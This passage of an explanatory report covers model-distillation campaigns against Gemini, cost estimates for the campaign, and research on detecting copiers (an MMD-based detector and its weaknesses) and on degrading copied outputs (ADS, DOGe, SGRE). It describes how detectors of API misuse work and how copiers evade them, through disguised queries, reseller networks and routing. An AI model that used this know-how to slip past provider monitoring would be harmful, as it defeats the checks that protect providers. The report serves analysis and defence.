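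A list of the languages would help decide between these explanations. If most of the prompts were in Japanese or French, which the open models of 2025 tended not to reason in, scarcity would look like the main motive. That would look much less likely if most were in Russian, because a developer could already get Russian traces from an open model by asking for them.

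## How much could a rival gain from 100,000 answers?

A hundred thousand of Gemini's answers could give a rival a useful start in a few areas, perhaps mathematics in Korean or programming in French, but they are far too few to reproduce Gemini. How much the senders gained depends on facts Google hasn't published, though simple arithmetic and several public experiments give a rough idea.

### Tokens and dollars

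Developers usually measure training data in tokens, but the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) counted only prompts. Converting one into the other requires the length of a typical exchange. In February 2026, Lambert assumed in Interconnects that an exchange with Anthropic's Claude ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. CNAS applied the same assumption to the Gemini campaign:

$$100{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 1 \text{ billion tokens}$$

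$$100{,}000 \times 25{,}000 = 2.5 \text{ billion tokens}$$

This figure may be too high. Lambert was estimating the traffic of two Chinese labs that, according to Anthropic, wanted Claude's skill at writing code and using tools, and a single exchange for that purpose can include whole files. Ordinary chatbot answers are much shorter. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on about 100,000 ChatGPT outputs, which came to at most 150 million tokens, or 1,500 per output. If Google hid Gemini's reasoning traces, as it says, the senders received only answers and summaries. A more realistic guess is then 2,000 tokens per exchange, or 200 million in total.

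The cost depends on which Gemini model the senders used, and GTIG doesn't say. In May 2025, Google charged $3.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched on. In November 2025, the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro cost $12 per million, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 3*. The table shows the campaign's cost at both rates, counting every token as output. This slightly overstates the cost because Google charges less for the questions.

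| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set | Cost with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cost with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 billion | 3% | $700 | $2,400 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 16% | $3,500 | $12,000 |
| 25,000 | 2.5 billion | 39% | $8,750 | $30,000 |

Even $30,000 is a small sum for a company that trains its own models. The total could be lower, since Google now charges half price for requests sent in batches. But Google also bills for hidden reasoning, so the senders may have paid for 25,000 tokens per exchange and received only a fraction of them.

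The table's comparison with R1 comes from *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (January 2025) by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI multiplied the roughly 800,000 examples in R1's fine-tuning set by an assumed 8,000 tokens each to get 6.4 billion tokens. (In a later newsletter, it assumed 5,000 tokens each, which gives 4 billion.) Olmo 3, the open model that Lambert helped to build, had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, so the Gemini campaign would amount to between 1% and 12.5% of it. Fine-tuning is only one part of post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total for post-training at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, another open model.

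Counting examples avoids having to guess their length. The 100,000 prompts are an eighth of R1's 800,000 examples and about a tenth of the million or so prompts that Lambert gives as the usual size of a fine-tuning set. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek of 150,000 exchanges with Claude, Lambert replied that so few were "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The known part of the Gemini campaign was smaller. But it was twice the 50,000-example limit of Google's own distillation product, and Google presumably wouldn't sell that product if 50,000 examples had no effect.

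### Good questions and suitable teachers

Two sets of 100,000 answers can differ greatly in value. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on what makes a good set of reasoning traces. A typical experiment trained a small student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 traces and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

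The student's score depended heavily on the source of the questions. When it trained on programming questions, it averaged 38.8 with the best source and 21.6 with the worst, with the same teacher and number of examples. Combining the two best sources gave 41.3, while combining 16 gave 36.4. Choosing hard questions, or questions that drew long answers, added about four to six points over choosing at random. Surprisingly, discarding wrong answers made no significant difference.

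GTIG inferred the senders' intentions from the breadth of their questions, but these results suggest that breadth has a drawback. If 100,000 prompts were spread evenly over ten languages and ten kinds of task, each combination would get only 1,000. That might be enough if the questions were good. The s1 experiment did very well with 1,000 examples from many subject areas, but its researchers had carefully selected them from 59,000. The tests that Guha and colleagues used may also understate the benefit of variety, because they don't measure how well a model translates a letter or explains a tax form.

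Some of the 100,000 prompts could have been repeats. Guha and colleagues found that asking the teacher the same question several times worked about as well as asking new ones, and they collected 16 answers per question for their final set. A rival who did the same with 100,000 prompts would need only 6,250 different questions. Lambert thinks finding good questions is often the hardest part of the work today, so if the senders had a good collection, they had done much of the work before contacting Gemini.

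Gemini may also not have suited the senders' student model. The best teacher in the experiments was QwQ-32B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1 did better than QwQ-32B on several of the tests, by 23 points on one, yet students learned less from it. A student trained on traces from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 0.5 on the programming tests, compared with 29.5 after training on QwQ-32B's.

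Researchers can't reliably predict such failures. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) notes that teachers' traces differ in length, content and style. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, for example, tend to write concise traces, while R1's are more detailed. Lambert reports that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo had great difficulty switching to the strongest available teachers. A rival with 100,000 Gemini answers would therefore have to test whether they helped and might find that answers from a free model worked better.

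### What imitation achieved before reasoning traces

In 2023, many developers believed they could match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this on models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, using a collection of answers almost exactly the size of the Gemini campaign's. They took the answers from conversations that users had already posted online, so they didn't have to query ChatGPT themselves.

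At first the results looked excellent. In a blind comparison, human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, Meta's base model, LLaMA, wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training on 150 million tokens it did so in 81%. Its tone also became more authoritative.

Its knowledge did not improve. The next table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The broad set is the large collection of conversations, and the targeted set is 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test.

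| Model | No imitation | Broad set | Targeted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The broad set made both student models worse, while a much smaller targeted set closed most of the gap between the larger one's score and ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use knowledge it already has. They expected broad imitation to need a dataset closer in size to the pre-training data.

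Reasoning traces changed this within two years, because they teach a model a method rather than new facts. When DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the most surprising thing about it was how few samples of good reasoning, about 800,000, could turn other models into reasoners (quoted in Willison, 2025). Base models had also become much stronger since LLaMA, so they had more ability for the traces to bring out.

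Guha and colleagues' results fit both the old finding and the new one. Their final student, trained on 1.2 million traces, improved from 8.0% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which often require specialist knowledge, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Both scores are too low for the drop to mean much, but there was clearly no improvement like the one in mathematics.

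The most important uncertainty about the Gemini campaign is therefore whether the senders obtained the reasoning traces. If they did, they could hope for the kind of improvement that R1's traces produced; otherwise they were in much the same position as the imitators of 2023, apart from having better base models to train.

### Epoch AI's measurements

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the most useful public estimate of how much distillation helps. It examines whether AI companies with a tenth of their rivals' computing power can keep up, and looks at what happened when DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

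| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training needed to reach a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. It takes the difference as a warning that the gain depends heavily on the test. For broader abilities, it cites Olmo 3, which beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the reasons, so Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. Its overall guess, which it calls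 weak, is that distillation can make a developer's computing power several times more effective but can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

According to a footnote in the newsletter, the students learned from R1's probabilities for each token. An API customer doesn't normally see these, so the R1 results might not apply to someone copying Gemini. But Guha and colleagues describe the same students as trained by plain supervised fine-tuning on questions, traces and answers. That description fits better with Epoch AI's own account of the training data as 800,000 written examples. If Guha and colleagues are right, a customer who obtained the traces could use the same method.

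The customer would need far more examples, though. DeepSeek used eight times as many as the number of prompts GTIG counted, and each included a full answer from a teacher model whose reasoning DeepSeek could read and filter.

### Large gains or a head start?

In June 2026, CNAS argued that distillation gives Chinese developers larger and faster gains than they could make alone. It mostly infers this from their behaviour. These skilled, well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market have put a lot of effort into distillation, and CNAS writes that this would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them.

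That argument is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how large the gains are. Companies routinely spend money on things that help a little, and distillation is cheap. If $30,000 buys 100,000 long exchanges with one of the best models in the world, a developer might try it even with a fairly small chance of success.

CNAS also relies on statements from people in the Chinese industry. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, urged the country's AI companies to stop depending on shortcuts. Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, seemed to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. These statements are better evidence of how common the practice is than of how much it achieves. For measurements, CNAS cites Epoch AI, whose newsletter quotes Lambert's judgement that about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

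CNAS divides Lambert's estimate for the campaigns against Claude, 150 to 400 billion tokens, among three companies and says that each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". That overstates the difference, because an equal share would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the size of that set. Each share would still be far more data than anyone could have obtained from the 100,000 prompts to Gemini.

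Lambert accepts that distillation helps but disputes how much. In February he wrote that it can bring "massive performance boosts" in an area where a developer has no training process of its own, but that it was not a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. In August he gave physics research as an example of such an area. A lab that is far behind could put some physics problems to a leading model and train on the answers to get its own model to the point where further training is possible. The lab would then go through a long process of generating and filtering more data, followed by extensive reinforcement learning.

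In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens of these in its first round of reinforcement learning, though the true figure could easily be half that. Two trillion is 800 times the highest estimate for the Gemini campaign. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

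CNAS answers that the stages reinforce one another. A model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it receives more rewards and learns more from them. A small improvement at the start could then grow. Epoch AI similarly observes, in discussing R1, that reinforcement learning works much better on a model that is already good, because a weak one rarely succeeds and so rarely gets rewarded.

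The disagreement is therefore about whether the head start lasts. A modest amount of distilled data could matter a great deal if reinforcement learning amplifies that head start. But if a developer with a strong base model would reach the same point a little later anyway, distillation mostly saves time.

Public experiments give some support to each side. Guha and colleagues trained their best student without reinforcement learning, yet in June 2025 it outperformed every other model of its size with public training data, including some trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that traces alone can improve a small model a great deal. *Olmo 3* (2025), by contrast, reports gains from each of three training stages, which were fine-tuning, then learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Neither project repeated its whole process without a teacher's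 traces, so neither result shows how much of the head start from traces remains at the end of training.

Both sides have a stake in the answer. CNAS wants sanctions on companies that distil American models without permission, and Lambert works on open models that depend on distillation. But Lambert's view seems to fit the Gemini campaign better, because CNAS's strongest evidence concerns campaigns that were together about 160 times as large.

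Interconnected, a newsletter separate from Lambert's Interconnects, predicts that an end to distillation would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. It reported in mid-2026, after visits to most of China's leading AI labs, that some of them distil mainly because they lack good data. American labs can buy such data from specialist companies, but China has no comparable industry. CNAS noticed the same shortage and took it as a sign of dependence. Interconnected expects Chinese companies to fill the gap if distillation stops, since selling data is not technically difficult.

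### An experiment that outsiders can't run

A developer could settle most of this question by training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it, and comparing the results.

According to CNAS, independent researchers can't run this experiment for the Chinese labs because they would need the developer's base model, its private training data, and the distilled answers, which are scattered across the records of several American companies. Even with all three, training a leading model twice would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Skipping one of the later training stages would be cheaper, but then the experiment couldn't show whether reinforcement learning amplifies the head start or erases it.

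Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. One would expect this if the labs had distilled programming and science from American models, but also, as CNAS acknowledges, if they had simply concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

Google has the prompts and answers from the Gemini campaign but not whatever model the senders trained, so it could measure the gain only partly, by training an open model on the 100,000 answers and seeing how much it improved. This first stage of training takes little computing time, and s1 needed only 26 minutes. GTIG doesn't mention having tried it. The senders could run the full experiment on their own model, and if they are a serious AI company, they probably did some version of it to find out whether the data was worth using.

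### What the campaign could have bought

The closest public comparison is an earlier set from the OpenThoughts project, which contained 114,000 questions, most of them mathematical, with R1's traces. A student model with seven billion weights scored 29.3% on the 2024 AIME after training on this set, up from 15.0% before. Its score on the PhD-level science questions rose from 24.6% to 44.1%, but its score on a programming test rose only from 36.2% to 38.8%. Models trained on the project's later sets did much better, but those sets were about ten times as large and had better questions.

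If the senders obtained Gemini's full traces and chose their questions well, they could have hoped for a similar result in the areas they covered. A stronger student model would have scored higher, as s1's did. They might also have gained a model that reasons in the user's language without losing accuracy, which is apparently what they wanted most. That could matter commercially even if the model remained well behind Gemini overall.

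If they received only answers and summaries, they probably gained less. The data could still have improved their model's style in Japanese or French, or taught it a narrow task that the questions covered thoroughly. It might also have helped them judge whether Gemini was a good enough teacher to justify a larger campaign. If Gemini suited their model badly, they may have thrown the answers away.

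None of these outcomes is a clone. GTIG wrote in its summary of researchers seeking to clone "proprietary logic", but when it explained the technique, it put "clone" in quotation marks and limited it to "select" capabilities. Even the student trained on 114,000 full traces solved barely a third as many AIME problems as its teacher. Gemini's wide knowledge comes from pre-training on vast amounts of text, and its skill on long tasks depends partly on reinforcement learning. A rival would have to supply both. Epoch AI estimated that the computing for those two stages cost about $6 million for R1, excluding experiments and salaries.

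## How does a provider tell copying from ordinary use?

A provider looks for patterns across many prompts, because a single prompt rarely reveals copying, and compares those patterns with what it knows about the accounts involved. It is often still unsure, because some honest customers behave much like copiers.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) says that Google detects extraction attempts continuously and recognised the campaign of 100,000 prompts in real time. Google disables the projects and accounts of people who misuse Gemini, and uses what it learns from them to improve its classifiers, programs that sort prompts into categories such as harmless and suspicious. But Google has not published how its detectors work, what they measure or how often they are wrong. GTIG advises other providers to monitor their APIs for patterns of extraction, but doesn't describe any.

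Copying is harder to recognise than most of the misuse in GTIG's report. When UNC795, a Chinese hacking group, tried to make Gemini produce content that Google's policies forbid, the attempts triggered safety systems and Gemini did not comply. A classifier can detect a request for malware from its content, but a request to solve a maths problem in Korean is an ordinary use of Gemini. It becomes copying only if the customer trains a model on the answer, which happens on the customer's own computers, where Google can't see it.

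### Four kinds of evidence

CNAS sorts a provider's evidence into four groups: the prompts, the customer's identity, the network the requests come from, and the customer's behaviour over time. None of these signs is conclusive, because honest customers can show them too.

| Evidence | What may look suspicious | Who else might look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Large numbers of requests for reasoning, invented training examples or grading | A company using a strong model to grade its own chatbot |
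| Identity | Login details that seem to come from an intermediary | A small firm that buys its software through a contractor |
| Network | An anonymising service, or a location that doesn't match the account | An employee working abroad |
| Behaviour | High volume, one template across many accounts, a quick switch to each new model | A testing company that tries every new model on its first day |

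Anthropic gives an example of a prompt similar to those it has seen copiers use. In it, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data, with full reasoning. A consultant might write the same thing. Anthropic says the purpose becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

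The Gemini campaign matches this description only in part. GTIG stressed how varied the questions were, so a detector for heavy use in one subject might have missed them. Google may have relied on something else, such as the instruction about language that they shared.

Anthropic has built several classifiers, including one for prompts that try to draw out Claude's reasoning. It also uses "behavioral fingerprinting", which presumably means recognising a customer by its habits even when it opens a new account. Other tools look for accounts that act together, such as those in one campaign that shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts, so honest researchers and founders now face tighter checks too.

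Less is public about OpenAI's methods. According to CNAS, OpenAI has observed that copiers change their evasion methods as it adds protections, so a detector that once worked well may miss newer copying. CNAS says that developers and cloud companies generally screen customers at sign-up, monitor traffic, run classifiers on prompts and search their stored logs for abuse.

The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest simpler signs. A provider can compare a customer's usage with the price of its subscription, and look for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage or send as much traffic as a large enterprise. The agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so each subscription gets far more use than one person would give it. But a company moving a finished product from another provider may also reach its limit on the first day.

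### A detector that outsiders can examine

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) of Florida State University published the full details of a detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. They assume that a provider has records of ordinary traffic but no examples of copying. The detector tests a whole window of traffic at once, normally 1,500 queries. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the entire service.

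A small language model called a sentence encoder first turns each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Queries with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The detector then gives every pair of vectors a similarity score:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls, and Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of $\sigma$.

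From these scores the detector calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far two collections differ as a whole. For a window of $m$ new queries, $x$, and a batch of $n$ past queries, $y$, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

This is the average similarity within the window plus the average similarity within the past batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

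In an invented example, two ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.4, so an ordinary window scores about 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0. A copier's queries follow a template, so their average similarity is 0.7 to one another but 0.45 to ordinary queries. A window of the copier's queries scores 0.7 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.2.

Two batches of ordinary traffic never match perfectly, so the detector needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. They then compared each new window with 20 past batches and raised an alarm if the average score was above the threshold. The calculation uses no examples of copying, so the provider doesn't need to know in advance what a copier's prompts look like.

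This threshold produced false alarms for 0.3% of ordinary windows, rather than the 5% or so one might expect, apparently because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than a single comparison. When Liu and colleagues used only one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%.

For the test, Liu and colleagues paired copying queries from four published methods with ordinary queries, making 14 pairs of datasets. One pair set a copier's medical questions against medical questions from real chatbot conversations. In several others, the copier used text derived from Wikipedia, and the ordinary queries were film reviews, news articles or similar material. The next table shows how often the detector raised an alarm as the copier's share of the window grew. It also gives results for two older approaches they adapted: Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of ordinary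 traffic, and PRADA, a detector from 2019.

| Copier's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detected copying very well when the copier sent at least 10% of the queries in a window. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows in which the copier sent only 5%, but it also wrongly flagged one in seven ordinary windows.

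MMD needs a lot of traffic, so it can't detect a campaign from its first few prompts. On five of the dataset pairs, it caught 74.4% of the windows with a 5% share when they contained 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when they contained 100. The delay would hardly matter if a copier sent 100 prompts per second, because 1,500 would arrive in 15 seconds, but a slow campaign could run for days before MMD had enough queries to detect it.

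The provider must also choose carefully which windows of traffic to examine. The 100,000 Gemini prompts would make up at least 5% of a stream only if the stream contained no more than 2 million prompts. They would have been a much smaller share of Gemini's entire traffic unless the campaign was extremely fast, so a detector of this kind would have to look at single accounts or groups of related ones.

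Liu and colleagues also simulated copiers who chose queries that looked more ordinary. On a film-review task, one such method reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the student model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. The researchers warn that a more determined copier might do better.

The method also needs a record of ordinary traffic that contains no queries from copiers, which is a more awkward weakness. When copiers had sent 5% of the queries in that record, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of the ordinary windows. A provider that has failed to notice copying for a year could unknowingly have such a record.

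The test was probably easier than spotting copying in real traffic. Film reviews differ from Wikipedia text whether or not anyone is copying a model, so some of the high scores may reflect a change of subject. Google receives questions on all kinds of subjects, and the mix changes over time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary traffic drifts and that they did not cover every language. Their standard encoder is built for English, while the Gemini campaign targeted other languages.

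### Why most flagged accounts could be innocent

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent accounts if copiers are rare. In an invented example, a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to copiers. Its detector flags 95% of the copiers and 1% of everyone else:

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \text{ copiers}$$

$$0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999 \text{ innocent accounts}$$

Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to a copier. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would lose about 105 honest customers for every copier it stopped. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, it would still flag about 3,000 innocent accounts. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

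A test like that of Liu and colleagues could not establish such a low rate. Their 0.3% represents about six false alarms in 2,100 ordinary windows. It also applies to windows of 1,500 queries, and many accounts never send that many.

A provider can identify copiers more accurately by combining different kinds of evidence. If it ran a second, equally accurate test on the flagged accounts, and that test made unrelated mistakes, a manageable list of about 90 copiers and 100 innocent accounts would remain. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a test of prompts and a test of volume may both wrongly flag a research group because it sends thousands of prompts in one template.

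The false alarms would also fall mainly on researchers, evaluators and heavy commercial users, rather than on people who ask for a recipe twice a week. If those groups held 20,000 of the million accounts in the example and accounted for all the false alarms, the detector would flag about half of those 20,000 accounts.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that every copying method it describes also has harmless uses. An evaluator who wants to know how well Gemini reasons in Korean would send thousands of difficult problems in the same format, ask for the full working, and repeat each question to see whether the answers agree. To Google, this would look a lot like the start of a copying campaign. GTIG said researchers were among those trying to clone Gemini, but did not explain how it told them apart from researchers trying to measure the model.

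A flag is therefore better used as a reason to investigate an account than to close it. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before any enforcement and a clear way for users to appeal. At half an hour per account, reviewing the 10,094 flagged accounts in the example would take one full-time reviewer about two and a half years. A provider might choose a milder automatic response, such as asking for proof of identity, lowering the customer's usage limit or altering the model's answers.

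### Why each provider sees only part of the traffic

These calculations depend on the provider being able to see who its customers are, which it often can't. CNAS gives the example of someone who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud platform. The request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts or the model's answers with the developer, so Anthropic may see little or nothing. Amazon also has less reason to look for copiers, because it earns money from many developers' models, including those of Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying.

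Google is better placed than Anthropic in this respect because it develops Gemini and also owns a cloud platform that sells it. But CNAS notes that privacy promises can limit what a cloud company does with customers' data, even internally. Separate teams, such as security and sales, may also hold the relevant evidence.

Routing services can also make copying harder to detect. A company such as OpenRouter sends each customer's request to whichever model offers the best price or performance. Customers have ordinary reasons to use such a service, such as being able to switch models during an outage. But the service may send requests under its own login details, so a model's provider may see one very large customer instead of thousands of small ones. If a copier's requests go to several providers, each of them sees only a fraction of the campaign.

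Unauthorised resellers hide their customers and mix a copier's requests with other people's coding and translation requests. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If the 100,000 Gemini prompts had come through a network of that size, each account would have sent an average of five, and no account would have stood out. CNAS observes that resellers can disguise a customer's identity, network and behaviour but can't hide the prompts, because the model has to read them to answer. A provider dealing with resellers therefore has to compare prompts across accounts that appear unrelated.

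### What rivals may tell one another

Providers could see more of a campaign by comparing their records. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* says they signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced AI. The Forum's *Progress Update* gives examples such as jailbreaks and biological weapons but does not mention distillation.

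In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had started sharing information through the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation. Anthropic also says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and that industry partners helped it confirm who was behind some campaigns.

The exchange seems narrow, however. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said that because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

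Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the leading AI companies told one another which customers looked suspicious and then all refused to serve them, a rejected customer could argue that the companies had conspired against it. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. The Justice Department acknowledges that this left industry without guidance. Together with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it has asked for comments on what new guidance should cover, including data sharing.

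Companies have clearer permission to warn one another about hackers than about copiers. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law explicitly protected such sharing. CNAS explains that distillation doesn't fit neatly into these rules, because copiers misuse a commercial service and don't need malware or a break-in.

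Another difficulty is that the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, restricts what American providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this covers regular sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange account details, network origins, hashed prompts and other evidence that doesn't reveal the content of messages.

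A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. With an ordinary hash, though, changing a single word produces a different code, so variations on a template wouldn't match. To match those, the companies would need a hash that gives similar codes to similar texts, which would also reveal more about what customers wrote.

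Sharing could reduce false alarms if a second company could use its own records to clear a customer whom the first had flagged. But if one provider wrongly flagged an evaluator, sharing might also cost the evaluator access to every leading model at once, and the evaluator would have trouble finding out why.

In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to a summary from the office of Senator Schiff, one of the sponsors, it would give companies a legal defence if they cooperate in good faith solely to address certain AI security risks. Just Security supports the bill and argues that antitrust fears are a central obstacle to cooperation. Its article is not neutral, because the writers had developed their own proposal for such a law, but Meserole's testimony supports their argument.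 They concede that commercial and personal rivalries may limit how much the companies want to work together.

The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay the release of a model, which is more controversial than sharing warnings. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration criticized a broader exemption AI companies sought for a coordinated slowdown. On 17 November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is enough for cooperation on AI safety or the agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

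Even if the bill passes, it may not help much with the attempts Google reported. Its provision on distillation covers only copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security, while GTIG attributed the attempts on Gemini to companies and researchers worldwide. Google and OpenAI would probably get no new protection for sharing information about a copier in Europe or Brazil, and at the start of an investigation they may not know which country the copier is in.

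## Can a provider spoil its answers for copiers without harming customers?

On the published evidence, a provider can only partly spoil its answers for copiers without harming customers. The methods that damage a student model most also tend to make the teacher's answers less accurate or harder to follow, and further training can sometimes repair the student.

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote in February 2026 that Google's real-time defences "can degrade student model performance". It described no method and gave no measurement. The statement would be true even if Google only showed summaries in place of Gemini's reasoning traces, since students learn much less without the traces. Researchers have published several methods that go further, called anti-distillation, which alter a model's outputs so that a student learns less from them. Most of the tests used small open models,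 and it is unknown whether Google uses any of these methods.

### Steering the teacher's choice of words

A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and often several tokens would do equally well. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues published in 2025, uses this freedom to steer the teacher towards tokens that would make a student trained on them worse.

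The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, write the altered probability of a token $v$ as

$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\ln p(v)+\lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new part is $\Delta(v)$, which is how much the stand-in's error on some task would rise after one small training step on $v$. The provider sets the strength of the defence with $\lambda$.

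A separate training step for every candidate token would be far too slow, so ADS prepares a second copy of the stand-in that is slightly worse at the task. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original stand-in does, ADS gives that token a bonus. Running both stand-ins alongside the teacher still slows the teacher down.

In an invented example, the teacher gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%, and only the second gets a bonus. A bonus of 0.3 changes the probabilities to about 63% and 37%. A bonus of 1.5 changes them to about 34% and 66%, so the teacher now usually writes the token that was originally less likely. This is harmless if the two tokens are synonyms, but not if the second is an arithmetic error.

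In a method called DOGe, the provider retrains the teacher model's last layer to keep its answers correct while making its word choices differ from what stand-in students would predict. The provider can't adjust the strength of this effect later without retraining.

*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with its own, SGRE. The teacher was a seven-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school word problems.

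| Defence | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74 | 66.25 |
| ADS | 71.71 | 28.37 |
| DOGe | 91.81 | 61.87 |
| SGRE | 90.74 | 19.02 |

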